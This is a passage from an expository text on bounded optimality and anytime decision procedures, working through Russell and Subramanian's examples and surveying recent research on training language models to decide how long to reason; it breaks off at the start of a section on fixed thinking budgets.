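- A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest V(l, M, E) of all programs that M can run, where V(l, M, E) is the value of the agent function that l produces.

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, V becomes an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

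Suppose a machine can read a million numbers a second. It is given a list of ten million random whole numbers and earns a reward if it correctly reports, within one second, whether their total is even. The perfectly rational agent function is always right. It is computable, since a simple program could find the answer in about ten seconds, but it is not feasible on this machine. The answer depends on every number in the list, so reading a tenth of them doesn't help. No program can do better than guessing, so one that guesses without reading anything is bounded-optimal. If nine lists in ten had an even total, the best program would always answer "even".

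The definition contains no separate charge for computing. Slow programs score badly because the world changes while they run.

Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for an agent with limited computing power, because the agent can't calculate what it should do. One can still ask which program would do best on average, and that question always has an answer.

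### Known deadlines and steady costs

Russell and Subramanian looked for bounded-optimal programs for a very simple machine. It has a set of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has finished, and then an unrelated problem begins.

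They use three procedures as an example. A has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, B has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and C has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For a six-second deadline, that is B. Running A first would delay B until the seventh second, which is too late.

If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of

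quality − c × running time

If each second of computation reduces the value of the result by 0.05, A has a net value of 0.10, B 0.25 and C 0.35, so the program should run C. Running A before C would lower the net value to 0.25, because the machine would use two more seconds and then discard A's answer. If each second reduces the value by more than 0.1, no procedure is worth running.

### Random deadlines

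An early answer becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, and the machine receives a signal when it comes. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of running A, B and C in that order. A finishes after 2 seconds and B after 7. C would finish after 14, so it never matters. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time and after 7 seconds 30 per cent of the time, so the value is

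0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Running B alone is also worth 0.25, since B has a quality of 0.5 and finishes in time with probability 0.5. Starting with A gives the machine a result to use if time runs out while B is running, which adds 0.1 on average, but it also delays B by two seconds, which loses 0.1. These cancel because quality is a tenth of the running time for all three procedures. If A had a quality of 0.25, running A and then B would be worth 0.275, while B alone would still be worth 0.25.

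A sequence is better even with the original qualities under another kind of random deadline. In the last column of the table, the deadline is equally likely to arrive in the next second however long the machine has already waited, and the average wait is 10 seconds.

| Program | Deadline spread evenly over 10 seconds | Constant risk, average 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.164 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.303 |
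| C | 0.21 | 0.348 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| A, C | 0.21 | 0.367 |
| B, C | 0.25 | 0.364 |
| A, B, C | 0.25 | 0.362 |

Under a constant risk, the best program runs A and then C. It is worth about 5 per cent more than C alone.

### Finding the best sequence

Checking every sequence is practical for three procedures but not for 40. Russell and Subramanian first narrow the search by proving that some optimal sequence runs its procedures in rising order of quality, since a worse answer is useless once the machine has a better one. With 40 procedures, this still leaves more than a trillion sequences.

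Dynamic programming makes the search manageable. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i finishing at time t. Then

S(i, t) = max { S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) × (1 − P(t)) }

where tᵢ and qᵢ are the running time and quality of procedure i, P(t) is the probability that the deadline has come by time t, and the maximum runs over the procedures k that could come just before i. Starting with i counts as following a procedure of quality zero. When i finishes, it raises the quality of the machine's answer from qₖ to qᵢ, but this helps only if the deadline has not yet come.

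When A runs before C under the constant risk, A finishes after 2 seconds and contributes 0.2 × 0.819, or 0.164. C finishes after 9 seconds and raises the quality by 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.407, or 0.203. The total is 0.367, as in the table.

The method takes time proportional to n² × L, where n is the number of procedures and L is the sum of their running times. For 40 procedures that take from 1 to 40 seconds, measured in whole seconds, n² × L is about 1.3 million. Russell and Subramanian also give faster methods for evenly spread and constant-risk deadlines.

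### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested these methods on a simulation of the mail-sorting machine. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network to read addresses. In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40. A network with running time t read an address correctly with probability 1 − exp(−0.9t). The machine could also reject a letter, which took no time.

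They compared the best sequence of networks with three programs that each used only one. The first used the best single network, the second used a network that would finish in time for half of the letters, and the third used one that would finish in time for 90 per cent. The score depended on accuracy, the share of letters rejected and the speed of sorting.

The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent more without extra hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them. A small network had usually produced an answer by the time an unexpectedly early letter arrived.

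The simpler rules worked well only at some arrival rates. The 90 per cent rule did badly when letters arrived three seconds apart or less on average, but it matched the best single network at longer intervals. The 50 per cent rule matched the best single network when letters came very quickly and was far worse when they came more than five seconds apart.

Russell and Subramanian then kept the average interval between letters at 20 seconds and varied the spread. As the spread grew, the sequence's score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network increased. This fits their result for known deadlines, since a single network is enough when letters arrive at fixed intervals.

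The proof that these sequences are optimal covers only programs that run a fixed list of procedures. It doesn't cover a program that chooses its second network based on the first one's reading, or one that combines several readings, and such a program might do better.

### Learning the procedures

The designer may have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. Russell and Subramanian suppose that a learning method produces one procedure for each running time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure's quality is within ε of the best possible for that running time. The designer also estimates its quality to within ε_q, with probability at least 1 − δ_q. If the designer builds the sequence that looks best according to these estimates, then

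V(best sequence) − V(learned sequence) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the best sequence.

The first term covers imperfect procedures, and the second counts the estimation error twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by ε_q and underrate a better one by the same amount. For example, if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the learned sequence falls short by at most 0.04. With five procedures in the best sequence and both δ and δ_q at 0.001, the stated probability is 99 per cent. But the designer compares sequences built from all the learned procedures, so the proof requires all their estimates to be accurate. Counting 40 estimates instead of five lowers the guaranteed probability to 95.5 per cent.

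A standard statistical bound shows that about 38,000 sample problems are enough to estimate one procedure's quality this accurately. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the running times and the probabilities for the deadline.

### A looser standard

A small change to the machine can change which program is best. With a known deadline of five seconds, for example, the best program runs B. On a machine 1.4 times as fast, C would finish in five seconds, so the best program would run C instead.

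Computer scientists avoid a similar difficulty when they compare algorithms. They care whether the time needed to sort n items grows like n² or like n log n, and ignore constant factors that depend on the machine. Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality allows the same kind of slack. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

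V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's lowest value across environments of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program would match every other program if it had a faster machine. More time on the old machine would not be equivalent, because the deadline might pass.

For problems with no time limit, where faster correct answers are better, this is the same as the usual standard for an optimal algorithm. But it means little if k is enormous, because a program can qualify even if it needs a machine a billion times as fast to match other programs.

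The looser standard allows a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the deadline or penalty for delay. It follows the doubling schedule, running the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures in the example, it does nothing at first, then runs A twice, then runs C.

On a machine four times as fast, A first finishes after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75, so at every moment the universal program's answer is at least as good as any program on the original machine could provide. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in ten seconds, the universal program is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

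Most of that improvement comes from the faster machine. A sequence designed for the faster machine and this deadline would be worth about 0.58, so the universal program loses only about 4 per cent by not being designed for it. On the original machine it would be worth only 0.16, because C would never finish in time.

A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If it receives a signal at the deadline, it can stop then. If its result loses value at a steady rate with delay, the program can't determine that rate from its own progress, so the designer has to supply a quality level at which to stop. This level resembles Simon's aspiration level, except that the designer calculates it from the best program for that rate.

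### Which environments should count?

Designers must decide which problems an agent should expect before they can look for the best program. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designers but finds no obvious way to make this choice.

A mistake about when the deadline will arrive can make an "optimal" program worse than a simple one. A designer who expects a constant risk in the three-procedure example will run A and then C. If the deadline is instead spread evenly over ten seconds, that program is worth 0.21, less than B alone. Running B and then C is worth 0.25 in one case and 0.364 in the other, so it is a better choice for a designer who considers both equally likely. But someone still has to decide how likely each case is.

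The choice is harder for general agents. Das imagines an agent that can hold a conversation, order food and buy a plane ticket. It has to share its memory and computing time among these tasks, so the best program overall may not be the best for any of them. If a specialist program beats the general one at a single task on the same machine, that is not evidence that the general program is badly designed.

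Das's answer is to test programs on problems that are as realistic as possible and use the best program known. He suggests choosing the one we would trust to make our own decisions in that area. In one example, Mary sees 100 cases in turn, predicts yes or no for each and scores a point for each correct answer. Updating all her beliefs by the rules of probability would take too much computing, and no practical learning method is clearly best in every field, so she has to choose a method based on how well it has worked on similar problems.

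This advice is sensible, but it relies on experiment rather than proof, so the best program found may still be far from the best one the machine could run.

### Can anyone find the best program?

Das also objects that the designer's problem may be intractable, meaning that no practical method is guaranteed to solve it. Schut and Wooldridge see the difficulty even in Tileworld, a simple grid where an agent moves towards holes that appear and disappear.

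Psychologists face a similar objection when they explain human thinking as a good use of limited brainpower. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three such explanations: resource rationality; the adaptive toolbox theory, in which people have a collection of simple rules suited to their surroundings; and massive modularity, in which the mind consists of many specialised parts. All three rely on evolution to provide the right design. Rich and colleagues argue that this merely assigns the intractable problem to evolution.

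*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* supports this with proofs that fitting a toolbox of rules to an environment is intractable under a range of assumptions. The problem remains even if the toolbox evolved along with its environment.

Like Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs about metareasoning, these results concern the worst case, so evolution and engineers can still make progress by keeping whatever works better. But the results weaken the argument that a program must be close to optimal because it went through a long selection process.

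Designers can also compare two programs without finding the best one. Das's rule is that if one program does better than another on the same expected problems with the same resources, the designer should use the better program. Following this rule requires only a score that includes the effects of delay, not a theory of bounded optimality. The theory adds the idea of a highest score that a program on the machine can reach.

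### Agents that outgrow their design

In Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem, the learning happens outside the agent, and the finished program doesn't change. They considered agents that learn for themselves to be one of the most interesting open questions. They expected that if such an agent's program were too small, no single configuration would remain best, and the agent would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

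The definition of bounded optimality still applies to agents that learn. A learning program stores what it learns in memory, and some program on the machine must have the best expected results over the agent's whole life. But the theorems about fixed lists of procedures do not apply, because those theorems assume that each new problem comes from the same distribution and does not depend on what the agent did before.

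*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes that agents that never stop learning should aim to earn the highest average reward with a limited amount of computation per time step. The limit forces an agent to act on a compact summary of its past, so it has to choose what to keep, whereas an agent with unlimited computation could draw every justified conclusion from everything it had seen.

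More computing power might not remove this need. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as part of an environment that carries out the agent's computations. However large the agent is, the environment has more capacity. If real agents are like this, they will always be too small in the sense that worried Russell and Subramanian, and they will always have more to learn.

Learning also lets an agent reuse the results of earlier computation. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI leaves out the agent's own computation, so it can't represent the computation saved by reusing a result. For an agent with limited computing power, a computation that doesn't help with the current decision may still be worthwhile if it makes many later decisions easier.

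### Choosing programs in games

The best program may also depend on which programs other agents use. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study games in which each player chooses a computer program instead of a move. A player's payoff depends on the moves the programs make and on the programs' complexity, which can include running time or memory use.

Their first example has only one player, who receives a large random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if computing is free, but should decline if working it out costs more than $1. About 3 per cent of odd numbers with 101 binary digits are prime, so a program that guessed "not prime" every time would lose about $27 on average.

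For any particular number, though, there is a program that prints the right answer without computing anything. It earns $2, but nobody can know which program it is without working out the answer. This is why it matters that bounded optimality depends on a program's performance over a whole range of problems, since if the range contains only one, the best program just prints a stored answer.

With more than one player, there may be no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Halpern and Pass consider a version that penalizes programs that make random choices more than programs that always make the same move. A player who chooses at random can then do better by always playing whichever move does best against the opponent's strategy. But if neither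 player chooses at random, at least one can do better by switching moves, so there is no equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by treating any opponents as a fixed part of the environment.

Computing costs can also create an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. If they play a known number of rounds, the standard theory predicts that they will always defect. Halpern and Pass consider "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. When both players use it, either can do better only by defecting in the last round, which gains 2 points in their example but requires keeping count of the rounds. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, a 2-point gain in the fiftieth round is worth only about 0.01 points at the start, so even a small cost for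 memory makes it better to keep cooperating.

Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which program is best, from experience or analysis, so their framework leaves out the effort of finding it. Bounded optimality likewise leaves out the designer's effort to find the best program.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises related work by Halpern and Pass for having agents assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. An agent with limited computing power can't make these probabilities obey the laws of probability, since that would itself require computation. For example, it may assign different probabilities to two equivalent statements because it hasn't noticed that they are equivalent. Bounded optimality avoids this objection because it judges a program only by its results, not by whether its beliefs are consistent.

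### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for agents that face an endless series of decisions. Each agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. For every decision, each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1. The agent also chooses an option and estimates the reward from it.

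The standard has two requirements. First, in the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if two conditions hold. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the actions it recommends, and the total reward from those tests must fall further and further below the total predicted.

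For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it eventually learns to choose the digit when the sure payment is less than 0.5 and the sure payment when it is more than 0.5. Unlike Savage's bettor, it doesn't have to calculate the digits.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent, which holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose wealth and influence. Each hypothesis also keeps receiving a small allowance, so it can win again and be retested. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

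This construction works for any series of decisions, whereas nobody has a general method for finding bounded-optimal programs. But it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. An agent could choose badly a million times and still meet the standard, so the theory can't show how best to use ten hours of computing on a single problem. The standard is also based only on the reward from the current decision, not on how that decision affects later ones.

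Both theories can handle an environment that predicts the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its own choice in advance and then have a reason to make the other one, which is a contradiction. A designer comparing programs avoids this contradiction, because a program that takes the first option gets 0.5 and one that takes the second gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns from experience to take the first option. They warn, however, that the contradiction could return for bounded optimality if the environment also predicts the designer.

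## Language models that learn when to stop thinking

Nobody can work out the best program for a machine that runs a large language model, so developers train a program instead. Since 2024, researchers have been training language models to control how long they think.

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, one token at a time. Each token takes a broadly similar amount of computation, so the length of the chain serves as a measure of running time. The model normally stops when it writes a marker that ends its thinking. Researchers can also cut the chain off earlier, add a phrase that prompts a final answer, and score that answer. Repeating this at many points along many chains gives a performance profile.

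### A price for each token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their training on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. If x is a question, y its correct answer and z a chain of thought, the reward for the chain is

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer. The last is a price per token, with γ set to 0.1. Training repeats this cycle five times:

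1. The model writes four chains for each question.
2. The program calculates each chain's reward and discards those below the average for that question.
3. The original model learns to imitate the remaining chains.

The questions covered school science, common sense, mathematics and logic. De Sabbata and colleagues compared the results with STaR, a similar method that keeps reasoning chains that lead to the right answer, however long they are. The scores in the table are rescaled accuracies.

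| Model | Score, STaR | Score, token price | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, token price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 47.4 | 50.1 | 223 | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.9 | 63.5 | 215 | 146 |

The differences in score are within the margin of error, so the main result is that the models used 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens. On a general-knowledge test they had not trained for, they used 36 and 28 per cent fewer, but the larger model's score fell from 40.2 to 36.4.

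A model that had learned the value of computation would shorten its reasoning most on questions where reasoning helps least. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without a chain of thought. With the token penalty, the smaller model's chains were 50 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 per cent under STaR. The penalty also shortened the larger model's chains overall, but they were 36 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones under both methods.

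The reward also differs from the classical value of computation, which depends on whether the agent's choice improves. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 1 per cent gets the same reward as raising it from 10 to 100 per cent, although in the first case the model will almost certainly still get the answer wrong. The comparison with not thinking has no effect on which chains the program keeps, because log P(y | x) is the same for all four chains and cancels when the program compares each one with their average.

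### Obeying a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with n between 100 and 4,000. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus

0.0003 × |n − tokens used|

A correct answer that missed the target length by 500 tokens therefore earned 0.85. A correct answer still earned more than a wrong one of exactly the target length, unless the correct answer missed the target by more than about 3,300 tokens. A model trained this way resembles a contract algorithm, because it must be given its running time at the start.

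In a second version, n is an upper limit. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

0.5 + α × (n − tokens used)

kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the limit is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.5 when it uses the whole limit and 0.8 when it uses half. Slightly exceeding the limit lowers the reward but does not remove it.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics and compared it with S1, which cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the trained model was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1. The exact-length version was about 1 per cent less accurate than the same model trained without length instructions. The upper-limit version matched that model's accuracy, sometimes with half as many tokens as the exact-length version.

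The average length was within about 3 per cent of the target on mathematics, but 20 to 40 per cent off on other subjects. Individual answers could miss the target by more, since those that are too long and those that are too short cancel out in an average.

Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, so the profile had diminishing returns. For a profile of the form Q(n) = a + k × ln(n) and a price of c per token, the slope rule gives

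n = k / c

For example, if each doubling of the number of tokens adds 5 percentage points of accuracy, and 1,000 tokens cost as much as 2 points are worth, the model should stop after about 3,600 tokens. If tokens cost half as much, it should use twice as many.

### Rewarding answers at many cut-offs

Users often don't know the right limit in advance. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, therefore trained a model to have a good answer ready whenever its thinking stops, which would make it an interruptible algorithm. They cut each chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and had the model give four short answers at each point. The reward is

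Σ Pⱼ × rⱼ

where rⱼ is the average score at cut-off j and Pⱼ is the probability of stopping there. If every cut-off is equally likely, this approximates the area under the performance profile.

The training also has to assign credit to the different parts of a chain. It compares the reward still to come with a baseline that combines the scores at earlier cut-offs with the average for a group of chains on the same question. Suppose one chain gives wrong answers at the first two cut-offs and right ones at the last two. Across the group, no answers are right at the first two cut-offs and 40 per cent are right at the last two. If the weight of earlier scores halves with each step back, the four stretches of the chain get credits of about 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.12, so the credit rises until the model finds the answer and then drops sharply.

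The baseline's published formula uses the scores at earlier cut-offs, although *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that the baseline ignores how scores at different cut-offs are related.

Qi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "standard training" means training that rewards only the final answer.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 cut-offs | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
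|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewarding only the last cut-off | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewarding all cut-offs equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

In the middle column, rewarding early answers accounts for only 1.1 of the 3 points gained over standard training. The rest came from the better baseline and from separately training the model to answer from an unfinished chain of thought.

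Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a chain into episodes, at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They want to minimise regret, which is the total gap, over all episodes, between the model's chance of answering correctly and that of the best possible model. Since nobody knows what the best model would achieve, they add a bonus for progress:

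progress = P(correct if stopped after the episode) − P(correct if stopped before it)

This is close to Russell and Wefald's expected benefit of a computation under the single-step assumption, except that it includes no penalty for time. An episode that helps only by setting up a later one gets no bonus, though the model still gets a reward if its final answer is right.

On five mathematics benchmarks, this training raised one small model's average accuracy from 54.5 to 55.9 per cent, compared with 55.0 for standard training. A second model rose from 44.9 to 47.1 per cent, compared with 46.0. These gains were two to three times those from standard training, as Qu and colleagues report, but standard training added only 0.5 and 1.1 points. They also report that the method needed about a third fewer tokens than standard training for the same performance. An explicit length penalty lowered the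 first model's accuracy to 50.8 per cent, so penalising token use does not always preserve accuracy, although it largely did for De Sabbata and colleagues.

In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) improve early answers without training. They have a model write 64 chains of reasoning for each task, cut them off at fixed lengths and score the resulting answers. They then put pairs of good and bad chains of equal length into the prompt as examples. On trip planning, mathematics and science questions, this raised the average score of the open model GPT-oss-120B from 37.7 to 62.6 at the largest cut-off.

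The "Anytime Index" measures progress as the area under a curve of the best average score so far, divided by the largest area possible. Because the curve can never fall, the index does not show any decline in the score. With ordinary prompting, GPT-oss-20B had an index of 58.2 on science questions, but its average score was 43.5 over all cut-offs and only 28.4 at the largest cut-off.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

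That decline violates monotonicity, the classical assumption that an answer never gets worse with more time. Qi and colleagues also make this assumption, reasoning that a longer chain contains the shorter one, so a perfect summariser could ignore the extra text and give the earlier answer.

But that would require what Zilberstein called recognisable quality, and a language model often cannot reliably identify the better of two answers.

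Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, show that longer reasoning can make a model less accurate on easy questions. They told models about, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to think longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to between 85 and 90. Its chains of thought often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant statements.

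Gema and colleagues sorted DeepSeek R1's answers to each question by the length of the reasoning chain, and accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest chains to 30 per cent for the longest. This is weaker evidence that length does harm, because a confused model may write more. The fall did not appear when they varied the requested length instead. On standard arithmetic tests, models remained accurate with longer thinking, and OpenAI's o3 improved on a version of the counting task with distracting computer code.

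Accuracy can also rise and then fall as a model thinks longer, a pattern that *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports in mid-sized models that researchers repeatedly prompted to keep thinking. The paper attributes much of the early gain to greater variety in the answers, which makes a correct one more likely even if the reasoning is no better. Using the same number of tokens for several separate chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote improved accuracy more consistently.

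*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of overthinking. It tested six open models on mathematics, science and programming, cutting each chain of thought at many points and sampling 16 answers at each point. On average, 64 per cent of the thinking came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below the peak.

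Some of that fall is probably due to chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent throughout a chain, and researchers measure it at 32 places with 16 answers each. The highest measurement will average about 75 per cent, so accuracy will seem to fall by 25 percentage points even though it hasn't changed. This may help explain why the measured fall was 17 points on difficult science questions but less than 2 on a mathematics benchmark that the models usually got right. On that benchmark, 79 per cent of the thinking came after the peak, so most of the thinking was wasteful but harmless.

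*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. Thinking after the first correct answer is "verbose" if the model keeps that answer and "harmful" if it loses it. They tested models mainly on questions about images, and found that stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points on average. Methods that stop thinking early removed up to half of the verbose thinking but did not reduce the harmful thinking.

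Luck could exaggerate this result as well. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten points would pick the right one at least once 94 per cent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful thinking should then be more common on multiple-choice questions, but they found it in 11 per cent of those and 24 per cent of questions with free answers.

If a performance profile rises and then falls, there is a best time to stop even when using more tokens carries no penalty. Some classical guarantees also fail, including the one for the doubling schedule, which assumes that longer runs never give worse results.

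Guan and colleagues also calculated how well ideal rules could do given the measured accuracy at every point. An ideal rule that picks a stopping point for each chain must do at least as well as one that sets a token limit for each question, which must do at least as well as one that only switches thinking on or off, because each rule's options include those of the simpler one. The published method they tested from each group fell short of that group's ideal.

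### A separate controller

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to monitor the reasoning model, without retraining the reasoning model itself. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads the reasoning so far. The controller then lets it continue or instructs it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. Unlike the controller that Dahal and colleagues tested at Meta, this one does not assign work or choose between approaches.

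The controller learns from several attempts at each question. Every correct attempt earns a fixed reward plus a bonus, which is largest for the shortest correct attempt and falls to zero for the longest. If the correct attempts take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the middle one gets half the maximum bonus. All wrong attempts receive the same penalty, whatever their length.

On three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, the controller raised the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent and cut the number of tokens it used by 47 per cent. With a 32-billion-parameter model it had not trained with, the controller cut tokens by 46 per cent while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1 per cent, compared with 62.3). Turning off that model's thinking cut tokens by 66 per cent but reduced accuracy to 57.3 per cent. Training mattered more than the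 controller's size, since the trained controller, with 4 billion parameters, led to an average accuracy 7.6 points higher than an untrained one with 552 billion.

The reward counts only the reasoning model's tokens. The controller is more than half the size of the smaller reasoning model and has to process the chain repeatedly, so the saving in total computation is probably less than 47 per cent.

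If all wrong answers get the same penalty, the controller doesn't learn to save tokens by ending a promising chain too soon, but it also has no reason to abandon a hopeless question. The upper-limit version of L1 has no reason to abandon one either, because its wrong answers get zero reward at any length. By contrast, the classical theory penalizes time whether or not the answer is right, so an agent that expects no progress should stop at once.

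### Effort settings

By 2025, commercial models offered several ways to control effort. Users could set a maximum number of thinking tokens for Claude models or switch thinking off. OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings, but no way to switch thinking off. Google's Gemini 2.5 also let users set a thinking budget, though Qi and colleagues point out that users often don't know which budget is best. In tests by Gema and colleagues, larger requested budgets led to longer chains of thought, but the correlation was modest.

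Developers also used methods from this research. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model with both of L1's rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A token limit sets a contract, while a setting such as "high" leaves the exact length of thinking to the model. In the theory's terms, such a setting is more like giving the model a value for time. It lets the length vary with the question, but this works only if the model can estimate how much thinking the question needs.

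Turning thinking on usually helps, even with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares GPT-5's "minimal" setting with its thinking mode on short factual questions. Thinking used an average of 477 tokens and raised accuracy from 20.1 to 41.4 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking raised accuracy from 12.6 to 22.4 per cent, but also raised the rate of false answers from 29.1 to 48.1 per cent. If both rates are shares of all questions, thinking made the model less useful to anyone for whom a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The best effort setting therefore depends on the user's utilities as well as the question.

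### How much of the theory the models use

De Sabbata and colleagues' reward and Qu and colleagues' progress bonus are the most direct applications of the theory, because they measure what thinking adds to an answer. Both require the correct answer, so they can be calculated only during training. On a new question, the model behaves in ways that training rewarded. This is a form of compilation, and under bounded optimality it would be judged by its results, minus a penalty for the time taken.

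Other work uses the theory's terms more loosely. Wen and colleagues describe overthinking as a failure to weigh the benefit of more computation against the resources it uses, but their controller never explicitly estimates that benefit. Oh and Gobet base a design for language models on psychological accounts of metacognition, but they don't test it or argue that it is optimal.

A model could still have learned to estimate the value of computation for itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested this directly with a prediction game. A simple rule, such as "the label is 1 for every number from 4 upwards", explained most of the examples, but a few did not fit. The exceptions might be noise or a sign of a more complicated rule. The model could pay to include complicated rules in its later predictions, which is worthwhile when

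gain per round × rounds left > price + value of the best alternative

Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on this game learned roughly when to pay, even when training rewarded only their net score. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not learn this. When they saw only the examples, the price and the number of rounds left, they made the same choice every time, even though their predictions had begun to shift towards the complicated rule.

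Li and colleagues then told the models how much they would gain per round. Three models that reasoned before choosing weighed this figure against the price and the remaining rounds in about the right proportions, while models that answered immediately did not. Without the figure, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. These three models could compare the benefit of a computation with its price only when they were told the benefit.

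## Designing a general system around a fixed thinking budget

Most of the theory's results concern one kind of problem at a time, but a general system handles many kinds, often under a limit that someone else sets. For example, a program that answers research questions for a medical laboratory might have thirty minutes to find out whether recent studies support the recommended dose of a drug. Suppose it has three procedures, each rated for quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

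| Procedure | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the current guideline | 3 minutes | 0.4 |
| Read the abstracts of all relevant studies | 12 minutes | 0.7 |
| Read the studies in full | 40 minutes | 0.9 |

### Building for the limit

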